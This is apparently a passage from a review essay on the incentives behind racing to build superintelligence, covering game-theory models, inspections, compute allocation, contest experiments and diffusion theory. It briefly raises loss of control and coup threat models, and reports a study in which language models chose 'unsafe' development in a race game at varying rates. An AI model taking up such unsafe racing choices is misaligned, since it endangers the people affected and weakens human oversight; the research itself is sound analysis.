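Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence point to a trust dilemma. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, rivals would have reason to attack the data centers before the project was finished. A system that strong would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control, and the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own government. In the Roussel model's terms, anyone who believes *W* is very high should also believe *C* is high.

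They illustrate the dilemma with invented payoffs. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races against a restrained rival gets 2, and the restrained rival gets 0. Their table lists two of these numbers in an unusual order, but the meaning is clear from the text. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than 50%. If racing against a restrained rival were worth more than mutual restraint, racing would be the better choice however confident the state was that its rival would hold back.

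Leaders are not always consistent, so they may not fear what the argument shows they should. Trump's statements in September 2026 combined a very high *W* with little fear of a catastrophe, a combination that leads to a race. The danger of a coup may not deter every leader either, since a president who expected to control the superintelligence might see that power as a benefit.

Much also depends on what a pause involves. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, assumes that nobody builds superintelligence while both sides pause. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, mutual restraint is then stable as long as the chance of a catastrophe is above 10%. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a pause that both sides keep has no loser. In the Roussel model, somebody still wins after a pause, so states that fear defeat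 have more reason to cheat. This favors a real halt over a race with better precautions, at least between states that are very afraid of losing. But a halt would have to last, and fear of losing would still affect how much proof each state wanted that the other was complying.

### What inspectors and diplomats could do

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that knows its rival is complying still gains by cheating, so even perfect inspections would not preserve an agreement by themselves. The agreement also has to include a punishment for detected cheating or a reward for complying.

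Abraham and colleagues consider countries that earn money from AI in each round until one of them reaches AGI. In the earlier example, speeding up gained a country 18 and added a catastrophe cost of 10, leaving a net temptation of 8. If each country keeps to one strategy until the end and the chance of reaching AGI is 50% in each round, offsetting that temptation requires a country to earn 8 more per round when both are careful than when it alone speeds up. If the chance is 5%, it has to earn only 0.4 more. Buyers who prefer more reliable systems could make up the difference, but their preference is much less likely to be enough when AGI seems close. Countries could also threaten to speed up for good after any cheating, though this threat deters little if the race might end next month. The sprint framing therefore makes an agreement harder to keep, because it makes the prize seem both exclusive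 and near.

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that repeating the game makes the competition worse. Adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

In a trust dilemma, inspections only have to make each side confident enough that the other will pause, and the confidence needed depends on what each side believes about the prize. In the Roussel model with equal states, a *C* of 2 and a *W* of 1, a state should pause if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will. If *W* is 0.7, it needs to be only 42% sure. The same inspections could therefore fail between governments that expect the winner to take everything and succeed between governments that expect to share the gains. Greater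 fear also lowers this threshold, to about 20% when *W* is 1 and *C* is 5.

Katzke and Futerman think that imperfect inspections would be enough and that states would need little enforcement. They expect a superintelligence project to require huge data centers that other countries could easily observe, and auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could supply further evidence. They also expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, so inspectors would not need to see many military secrets.

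That was already doubtful by 2026. Companies sell the same frontier models that help them develop the next ones, so the ordinary AI business overlaps with work toward superintelligence. Satellite images can reveal a data center but not what its chips are computing. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient training, or training spread across many sites, would make their plan harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

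Tan expects inspections to calm a race while AGI is far off, but if they showed a country that its rival was about to finish, that country might rush out an unsafe system of its own. He recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the prize.

Governments that don't fear AI are unlikely to let inspectors in. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that countries accepted nuclear inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war would be unacceptable. It assumes that states as worried about AI would also give up some sovereignty. If that is right, a leader's opinion of the danger affects both whether the leader wants to race and what evidence the other side can get.

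Diplomats can also try to make losing less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to convince its rival that it would not use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The rival can't observe the state's intentions, so it must infer them from the state's behavior. A convincing signal would lower the rival's *W* without changing the technology.

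### Beliefs that nobody has measured

Nobody has measured *W* or *C* for Trump, Xi or their advisers. Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as a fact about the world and leave differing beliefs for future work, but they argue that leaders increasingly perceive it as high. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, calling for a six-month pause; a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park later that year; and several new government safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has spread among researchers, the public and officials, but not how a head of government compares a catastrophe with a defeat. They also cite Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked.

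Leaders may also disagree with the model's 15% chance of a catastrophe. If a leader put that chance at only 1%, and racing still made a state just as fast, *C* would have to be nearly 38, instead of 1.59, before pausing was the better reply to a rival that pauses.

The two governments may also hold different beliefs. Suppose both expect the winner to take everything, but *C* is 1 for the American leader and 5 for the Chinese leader. The United States then races whatever China does. China would pause if the United States did, but since the United States won't, China should race as well. Better evidence that Xi fears losing control of AI would not be enough to predict Chinese restraint, because one unafraid government can start a race between two equal states.

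We also can't infer governments' beliefs from what they do. A state races in a prisoner's dilemma, but it also races in a trust dilemma if it expects its rival to. The American refusal to slow down in September 2026 fits either game. A better test would be whether a government kept to a pause when it could confirm that its rival was doing the same. Rendall and colleagues present two very different guesses about what leaders believe. They suggest that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but they also quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

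The models are more useful for testing arguments than for predicting what governments will do. They refute the claim that self-interested states must race however dangerous AI is, but they can't show that Washington and Beijing are afraid enough, or trust each other enough, to stop. Their result about the prize depends less on these unknowns. In the models by Roussel, Tan and Abraham and their colleagues, a state has less to gain from racing if the loser keeps more. Persuading leaders that the gains will spread should therefore help, even if nobody knows how much they fear a catastrophe.

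## An estimate of how much rivalry speeds up AI companies

The models of two states treat each country as a single developer. In the United States, though, companies build frontier AI, and national policy sets how fast they may go. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan estimates how much of the companies' speed comes from competing with each other. In the main example, three rival companies get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months. If a common rule held them to the pace that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months.

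### Compute, danger and the prize

The dangerous stage, which Gan calls the takeoff period, starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, each company divides its computing power among customers, capability research (which makes models stronger) and safety research. The racing companies put 50% into capability research and 5% into safety, which leaves 45% for customers.

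Capability research gets faster as models improve, because the models help with it. A company needs four times as much computing power to do this research twice as fast.

Using a powerful model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both risks from then on. A year of research at the 5% level cuts all later danger by almost two-thirds. Going slower gives researchers more time to learn before each advance, but it also means more months of risk from existing models.

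A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three. If none occurs, each company keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins commercial leadership, a prize worth as much as all three businesses together. Finishing earlier raises a company's chance of winning, from a third when all three finish at the same time to 55% when it finishes a year ahead of both rivals.

### Two reasons to go too fast

A company that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance at the prize. The three companies gain nothing as a group, because one of them will win whatever the pace. Gan calls this part of the problem the contest. The other part is that a company risking a catastrophe counts only the loss of its own business, although the catastrophe would destroy all three.

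The model combines these into a hurdle, which is how much another month of delay must reduce the total danger before a company will accept it. Under a common rule, the hurdle is 0.25%, the monthly rate at which the companies discount future income. For a racing company it is

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

The discount rate is multiplied by three because each company counts only a third of the harm. The rest of the calculation reflects the contest between companies, where 7.5% measures how much a month's head start helps, 2 is the number of rivals, and 0.5 is the prize's share of the industry's value. A racing company therefore rejects many delays that would be well worthwhile for the group.

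Without the contest, the companies would put only 0.33% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. The common rule would lower research to 0.06% and the risk to about 6%. By this estimate, the contest accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule.

If the companies first start counting all the harm they might cause, that alone reduces the risk to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only 39% of the difference. The order matters because the two problems multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the harm will take three times as much risk for the same prize. Gan also repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at racing speed.

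| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the difference, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

When the technology is less dangerous, rivalry explains less than half of the difference on average, so whether rivalry is the main problem depends on how dangerous AI is.

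The model also gives a rough estimate of how believing in an exclusive prize could speed up the companies and increase the risk. If a head start mattered half as much, or the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the companies would take about 29 months and the risk would be 49%. If a head start mattered twice as much, they would put every chip they could into capability research and finish in under 15 months, and the risk would be 81%.

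### Why safety spending can't replace delay

If a government made every company put 25% of its computing power into safety, five times as much as before, the risk would fall from 75.0% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%. The speed rule alone would lower it to 5.8%, so most of the improvement comes from going slower.

One reason is that five times as many chips make safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast. Half of the learning in the model needs time but no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns. The companies also respond to the lower danger by racing harder. They raise capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the safety requirement allows, and stop serving customers. If they had kept to their old speed, the risk would be about 46% under the model's formulas.

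By the end of the takeoff period, 69 months of ordinary safety spending have produced about 2.7 times as much safety knowledge as 16 months of the larger budget. Even a common rule that can delay the finish by at most 12 months reduces the risk to 47% with no extra safety spending.

Nobody knows whether half of real safety learning depends only on time. If researchers were mainly short of chips, spending would achieve more than it does here. The timing of spending also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one company with no rivals that diverts computing power from its customers to safety. Devoting a constant share of about 15% to safety lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Starting with more than a third and tapering off lowers it to 51% for the same loss to customers, because knowledge gained early protects against all later risks.

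Some proposals combine the two approaches. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests reserving at least 25% for safety research and at least 70% for outside customers. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, so the companies could not respond by racing harder.

The White House Accord, with its voluntary monitoring and audits, contains no such limit. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up, and that turning its terms into law would not change this. If audits made safety research more productive, the companies would go faster, which would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit. Audits might help more than this, because the model leaves out the possibility that an auditor could discover a dangerous system and persuade the company's board to stop work on it.

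A company could also slow down by itself, as David Sacks told frightened companies to do. In the model, if one company adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is only about a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three companies, but nearly as large as when all three must spend 25% on safety.

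### Publishing every discovery

In the model, the race disappears if every company immediately publishes its capability findings. No company can get ahead, so speed no longer helps any of them win the prize. Each company's research also advances all the others, which spreads the benefit of its speed as widely as the danger. Each company then has no more reason to hurry than the group does, so they all slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule, without anyone enforcing it.

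Real open releases are very different. A company that publishes a model six months after building it has had a six-month head start. Releasing an open-weight model also doesn't reveal the experiments behind it or the company's work on the next one. Foreign competitors can also read whatever American companies publish, which Gan leaves out.

The same reasoning may be more useful on a smaller scale. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project wants companies to publish nearly everything they do with the computing power they are required to use for safety research. A company that secretly used it for capability research would fund that research alone and share the results with its competitors.

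### How much to trust the numbers

The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies all come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan also needed an estimate of how quickly safety research reduces danger, so the paper takes the project's guess that good regulation could lower the risk to about 40% and treats that as the effect of a 12-month pause. This is a loose match, because the project was describing a system of outside risk assessments.

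That number matters a great deal because if safety research yielded nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and in the model even a common rule would not slow anyone down. The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland over how long alignment will take therefore also bears on whether Gan's 69 months would be useful.

Gan also assumed the strength of the contest rather than measuring it, choosing the strength that would make racing companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research. The 50% figure is reasonable, since Gan cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic spent about 60% in 2025. But these estimates don't show why the companies spent so much. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to put half their computing power into capability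 research if they took a 75% risk of catastrophe fully into account.

Perhaps they think the risk is much lower. If the risk at racing speed is below about 12%, companies would put more than the assumed 50% into research even if speed did nothing to help them win, so no strength of contest fits that assumption. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan replies, reasonably, that the model's figure should be higher than such estimates because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff. But an executive who sincerely puts the risk at 10% would have reason to hurry even without a rival.

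The fit also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, a threshold within the 9 to 18 month range of medians in published forecasts. In a short takeoff, each month with a dangerous model carries more risk, so finishing quickly avoids more of it. This failure is less damaging because, if the contest keeps its original strength, the companies race at the maximum, and removing the contest first still closes about 91% of the gap.

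### When companies can respond to each other

Companies in Gan's model choose one research level and keep it, so none can slow down on condition that the others do. Some real executives have considered doing this. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed that this would be better.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate, and a disaster is possible only when the leading company's technology gets ahead of it. The result depends on how the danger compares with two thresholds:

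- Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), the companies race.
- Between that and (1 − *g*) × *α*, they may race forever or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*) × *α*, racing forever is no longer stable, but keeping pace is.

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, *α* is how strongly a company's profits grow as its own technology improves, and *β* is how strongly they shrink as its rival's technology improves. When *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If *g* rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier, whereas in Gan's model it leads companies to race harder.

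In these formulas, the size of the prize and its exclusivity have different effects. A higher *α* raises both thresholds, so companies race at greater levels of danger. A higher *β*, meaning that companies mostly take profits from each other, lowers the first threshold but does not change the second, at least when the danger does not depend on how far the technology gets ahead of safety. Two companies that gain little by advancing together have more to gain from a truce. Fierce rivalry therefore makes the outcome depend more on trust, but it does not make a race inevitable.

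Restraint is harder to sustain when companies hide their best models, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival notices. This is an argument for the permanent outside evaluators Amodei proposed. But more openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that cannot restart once they stop. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may keep going until disaster. If it travels faster, each may be tempted to wait for the other to stop first, which can destroy an agreement that worked before. If it travels very fast, stopping becomes safe again.

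*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches results closer to Gan's. In its model, companies divide resources between speed and safety, and the share of the industry's resources that goes to speed grows with the number of companies. Above a certain number, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this is because a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, which is also why the states in David Tan's model race. Gan likewise finds that more companies make the outcome worse, with a risk of 53% for two companies, 75% for three and 81% for four.

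In their model, subsidizing AI companies in the hope of safer AI can have the opposite effect. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are few companies, because each firm can do more safety work, but more dangerous when the race is crowded.

### A rival abroad

Gan arrived at 69 months by assuming that no foreign company is racing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a country that is six months behind and, as in ChinaTalk's estimates, learns much from the leader. In the model, that country needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops completely, so a lead might allow about twice as much delay as Amodei's rule implies.

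At the common rule's pace, the leader would not get 69 months, because the follower overtakes it after about 14. The best constant pace that keeps the leader ahead leaves a 57% risk of catastrophe worldwide, compared with 80% if both countries race, and more than half of the remaining risk comes from the follower. If the leader instead stops for 12 months and moves its research computing power to safety, the risk falls to 29%, but the leader has lost its whole lead by the end.

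Rivalry also changes the choice of when to slow down. The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down late in the takeoff period, when models are most dangerous and most useful for safety research. Gan finds that slowing down then, through a monthly limit on risk, lowers the risk from the leader's own companies from 75% to 65%. But it raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up just as the technology becomes most dangerous.

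If both countries pause for two years, the risk falls to 7%. All these figures depend on the assumption that the danger ends as soon as one country completes the takeoff safely. If the other country can still cause a catastrophe afterward, the risk is 79% even with the joint pause.

A joint pause also becomes harder to keep over time. Because computing power keeps growing, a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats after two years needs less than six. Inspectors then have to work faster, and monitoring costs more. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring until about month 19, or about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

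Whether the follower would want to cheat depends on how much it values a temporary lead. In one version of the example, it cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and overtakes the leader, which does not respond. The leader still finishes first after the pause ends because it has far more computing power. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if being ahead for a while is valuable even if it doesn't finish first, for instance because a country could use its temporary advantage against its rival.

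## Experiments in which people race and choose how safely to develop

Gan had to assume how strongly a head start tempts companies to hurry. Experiments can measure how people respond to a rival, at least when the prizes are small. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a version of the game that Han and colleagues analyzed in 2019.

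### A race for two pounds

Participants recruited online played in pairs, each running a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, they chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

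Unsafe development also paid more in each round. But at the end, the winner, and only the winner, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players have a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe will tie and earn 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step. Even in the 90% group, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points.

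Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported none of them. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but after the first round, the 90% group chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time and the 60% group 55.8%. The researchers also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how they raced, but it did not.

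They added the 10% group later, and people in it chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The gap is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in the main regressions, which cover 338 participants and account for their backgrounds. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, about 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people respond to the level of danger. If leaders were also insensitive to it, fear of a catastrophe would restrain them less than Roussel and colleagues' model implies.

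### Following an unsafe rival

The clearer results came from unplanned analyses of what predicted an Unsafe choice from the second round on. In the table, a positive number means Unsafe was more likely, and *p* is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| Predictor | Leaving out the player's first choice | Including the player's first choice |
|---|---|---|
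| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) |
| Each step the player is ahead | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) |
| Change in the effect of each step if the player chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.448 (*p* = 0.016) | 0.466 (*p* = 0.011) |

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. Its coefficient of 0.607 means that a player who would otherwise have an even chance of choosing Unsafe would choose it about 65% of the time if the rival had just done so.

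The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely than players who were behind, but the effect is significant only in the regression that includes the player's first choice. Even there, it applies to cases where both players had chosen Safe in the last round. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the coefficients add up to 0.17, so a lead was associated with slightly *more* Unsafe play. One likely reason is that Unsafe moves create leads, so players who prefer Unsafe are often ahead.

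Both effects also narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in the regression the researchers had planned in advance (*p* ≈ 0.06 for each). They caution against concluding from any of these figures that one move caused the next, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

The experiment's main limit as evidence on how belief in an AI windfall affects safety is that the prize was always 100 points. Losers kept only their small earnings from each round, so the contest was always close to winner-take-all. The experiment didn't test whether people would be more careful if the loser received a large share, or less careful if the prize were bigger. It also left out shared catastrophes, since a setback hurt only the winner. A player who was far behind therefore risked little by choosing Unsafe, which may exaggerate any effect of falling behind.

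### Contests with more and less exclusive prizes

Economists have varied how exclusive the prize is, but in simpler contests about risk in general. In the most useful of these, *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024), 336 students at Wuhan University each placed 100 markers on the numbers from 0 to 50, keeping the average at 9 or below. A computer then picked one marker at random as the student's score, and the highest score in the group won. A cautious student could put every marker on 9, while a gambler could put most on 0 and the rest on high numbers.

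Five versions of the contest had four players and the same total prize of 400 points, and differed only in how the players shared it. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how much risk students took.

| Prizes from first to last place | Predicted risk | Risk students took |
|---|---|---|
| 370, 10, 10, 10 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 270, 90, 30, 10 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 190, 130, 70, 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
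| 150, 140, 100, 10 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 130, 130, 130, 10 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Students took more than twice as much risk when the winner took nearly everything as when only the last player missed out. Starting from the most unequal split, moving 100 points from the winner to the players in second and third place cut risk by about a third, but the next step toward equality made no significant difference. If AI companies behaved similarly, giving the runners-up a modest share could reduce risk more than evening out the shares further.

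Risk also rose with the number of rivals. With the prizes for winning and losing held constant, risk was 6.2 with two players and 9.2 with four. Gan's model and the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also predict more danger when a race has more competitors.

These results apply better to several companies than to two states. Taking risks carried no penalty in this contest. Under that condition, Fang and colleagues' theory predicts that narrowing the gap between two players' prizes won't change how much risk they take, because each still just wants to beat the other. But in the AI race models, risk can destroy the prize, so sharing it reduces risk-taking even with two rivals. Fang and colleagues' theory also predicts that sharing can sometimes increase risk-taking. If four players compete for prizes of 4, 3, 2 and 1, moving 0.75 from first place to last should have this effect, because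 finishing last is no longer so bad.

In *Grind or Gamble?*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016) made risk costly. They put 237 people in Copenhagen into groups of three to compete for a total of 360 Danish kroner. Players could pay to raise their average performance (effort) or to make it more variable (risk). The instructions compared this to firing an old cannon, which a player could move forward or give a longer, less stable barrel. Both choices ran from 0 to 30, and every group competed under four different divisions of the prize.

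| Prizes in kroner | Effort | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 13.8 | 3.9 |

People bought the most risk in the winner-take-all contest, but they made no more effort there than in the next two contests. The theory predicted a larger difference in risk, with players buying 10 units in the winner-take-all contest and none in the others.

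Other experiments mostly had similar results. *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) found that people took more risk when a smaller proportion of them could win. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared two players with eight, and contests where luck mattered with contests where the best performance always won. People were especially prone to take risks when there were eight players and the best performance always won. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model similarly predicts less safety when a small advantage is enough to win.

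The finding that people follow an unsafe rival also has some support. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) ran tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive one, fewer than 10% of participants took no risk in the first rounds, and the previous winner's choice strongly affected how much risk the others took next. Participants took less risk when they were no longer told what the winner had done. Because the researchers controlled whether participants had this information, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than the regressions from the AI race.

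Falling behind doesn't always make people work harder, however. *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) compared a series of small prizes with one large prize that also depended on past performance. People who were behind worked harder than the leaders when the prizes were small and repeated, but the single large prize intimidated them. The experiment measured effort, not risk, but a country that thinks it has already lost a winner-take-all race might likewise give up instead of taking more risks.

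Exclusive prizes may also make people less honest. In *Honesty in tournaments*, Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2014) had pairs compete by reporting die rolls. People were more honest when the gap between the prizes was small. In *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014) found more dishonesty when they paid only the winner than when they paid everyone for each piece of work. When participants could choose how to be paid, the more dishonest ones chose competition more often. These results are a reason to have outsiders check what AI companies report about their own safety tests.

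### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven language models with the people who had already played the two-player AI race. Each model played against a copy of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano nearly matched the human average but played differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of people's next choice, but it only weakly predicted GPT-5.4-nano's.

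The people also varied much more than any one model. When the researchers sorted the races into 11 common patterns, the people's races fell into all 11, while Claude Opus 5's fell into only two. Some models responded more strongly to risk than people did. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high.

In the models tested this way, instructions that described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, attitude to risk had predicted almost nothing about their choices.

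It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The detailed comprehension test covered a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Language models would be a cheap way to test many different prizes, but these results give little reason to think the models would respond as people do.

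### From paid participants to governments

Participants in the AI race experiment risked losing only a few pounds, and nobody else suffered if things went wrong, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to what a government would do. Whether the direction of the effects carries over depends on how government decisions differ from laboratory decisions.

Expertise may not remove the pressure to gamble. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports experiments with 657 finance professionals in which both rankings and tournament pay made those who were behind take more risk. A follow-up, *Social motives and risk-taking in investment decisions* (2021), found that professionals did this mainly for their own satisfaction, while students did it mainly for their reputations. Students took almost as much risk as professionals when the researchers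 announced the winners or losers publicly. National leaders compete in public, so they may feel both motives.

In the Copenhagen experiment, people who did better on a test of careful reasoning bought less risk, except in the winner-take-all contest, where buying some risk was the best strategy. Good advisers might similarly restrain a government by correcting its misjudgments of the danger or the prize, but they may do little if the government is right that the winner will take everything.

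The AI race in the experiment took minutes, and each player saw the rival's latest move before choosing again. A race between governments could outlast the leaders who started it, and those leaders may care more about the next election than about a distant prize or catastrophe. Governments also have to guess how careful their rivals are. If they copy an unsafe rival, as the participants did, a false report that the other side has dropped its precautions could lead them to drop their own.

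Voters may punish a leader for falling behind in the race, but they may also want a pause, as many Trump supporters did in 2026. Officials within a government can also disagree. American chip policy came out of arguments between officials who wanted different things, and these experiments include nothing similar.

The results probably apply better to AI companies, where a few executives make repeated decisions against several rivals they can watch closely. Even for companies, the contests with different prizes tested the effect of the prize itself, because participants knew exactly what each place would pay. Nobody knows what second place in AI will be worth, so a closer test would keep the real prize the same and give people different forecasts of how much the loser would keep.

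## The argument that spreading AI matters more than building it first

The players in these contests knew what they would receive for finishing second, but governments have to guess what second place in AI would bring. Supporters of the diffusion framing guess that the second country to build advanced AI could still end up ahead if its factories, hospitals and offices made better use of it. If they are right, a country would lose much less from a few months' delay for safety than the sprint framing implies.

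RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong kind of competition. It attributes to national security circles the belief that AGI will be a distinct capability and that the contest to introduce it first will end within a few years. The paper instead predicts an "AI diffusion marathon", and most of it sets out a national strategy for spreading AI. RAND has no single position on this, since it also published Sytsma's model, in which a modest early lead can become permanent.

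CNAS (2025) had argued two months earlier that American models would not win the contest just by beating China's DeepSeek and Kimi K2 on benchmarks. Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races between the two countries, including one to bring AI into national security agencies, so a country could build the best model and still lose most of them.

### Ding's theory of technology and national power

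*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a 2024 book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, supplied much of the historical evidence for this view. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and make other inventions more useful. He thinks a country rises by spreading such a technology through more of its economy than its rivals do, which raises productivity in nearly every industry. According to an older theory, a country rises by dominating the most important new industries.

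The spread of a new technology usually takes decades, partly because people have to adapt it to each use. Ding therefore puts most weight on educating and training large numbers of engineers in the right skills. Drezner, Wei and colleagues debated the theory with Ding in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025). In his reply, Ding notes that this training came from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes during the first industrial revolution and from computer science degrees during the third.

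In the late 19th century, Germany had the most admired chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. It had machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through many kinds of manufacturing. Yet American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, according to a *New Yorker* summary of Ding's findings. This shows that a country can lead without inventing most of what it uses. It is weaker evidence that inventing first doesn't help, because a share just under a third could still be the largest among several competing industrial countries.

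### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

Japan is a useful test because the older theory predicted that it would overtake the United States. In the 1980s, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and other promising industries. Japan's output per person peaked at around 85% of the American level in the first half of the 1990s, and its total output peaked at 71%. Japan then fell back. In Ding's account, computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, which made America's productivity boom of the 1990s possible.

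The 71% figure probably exaggerates how close Japan's economy came to the size of America's. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so at 85% of American output per person, its economy would have been about 43% as large. The 71% figure probably reflects the strong yen of the time.

David Kang, a reviewer in Drezner and colleagues' debate, thinks Japan was always too small to catch up, and that its governments then failed to make necessary reforms. Japan's economy grew from $4.7 trillion in 1990 to $6.2 trillion in 2019, or about 1% a year. If it had grown 3% a year, it would have reached about $11 trillion. Ding replies that national power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan ranked among the top six countries on a measure that combines the two.

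That reply deals with Japan's size better than with its politics. A country that avoids reform might adopt computers slowly for the same reasons it grows slowly, which would make slow adoption a symptom rather than a cause. Japan also had a property and stock market crash in the early 1990s. The case shows that dominating the most admired industries was not enough, but it can't show how much of the outcome was due to computers.

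Daniel Drezner raises a practical difficulty. If Ding is right, the policies that change the balance of power take effect decades later, after the leaders who chose them have left office. It is also hard to predict which technologies will become general-purpose.

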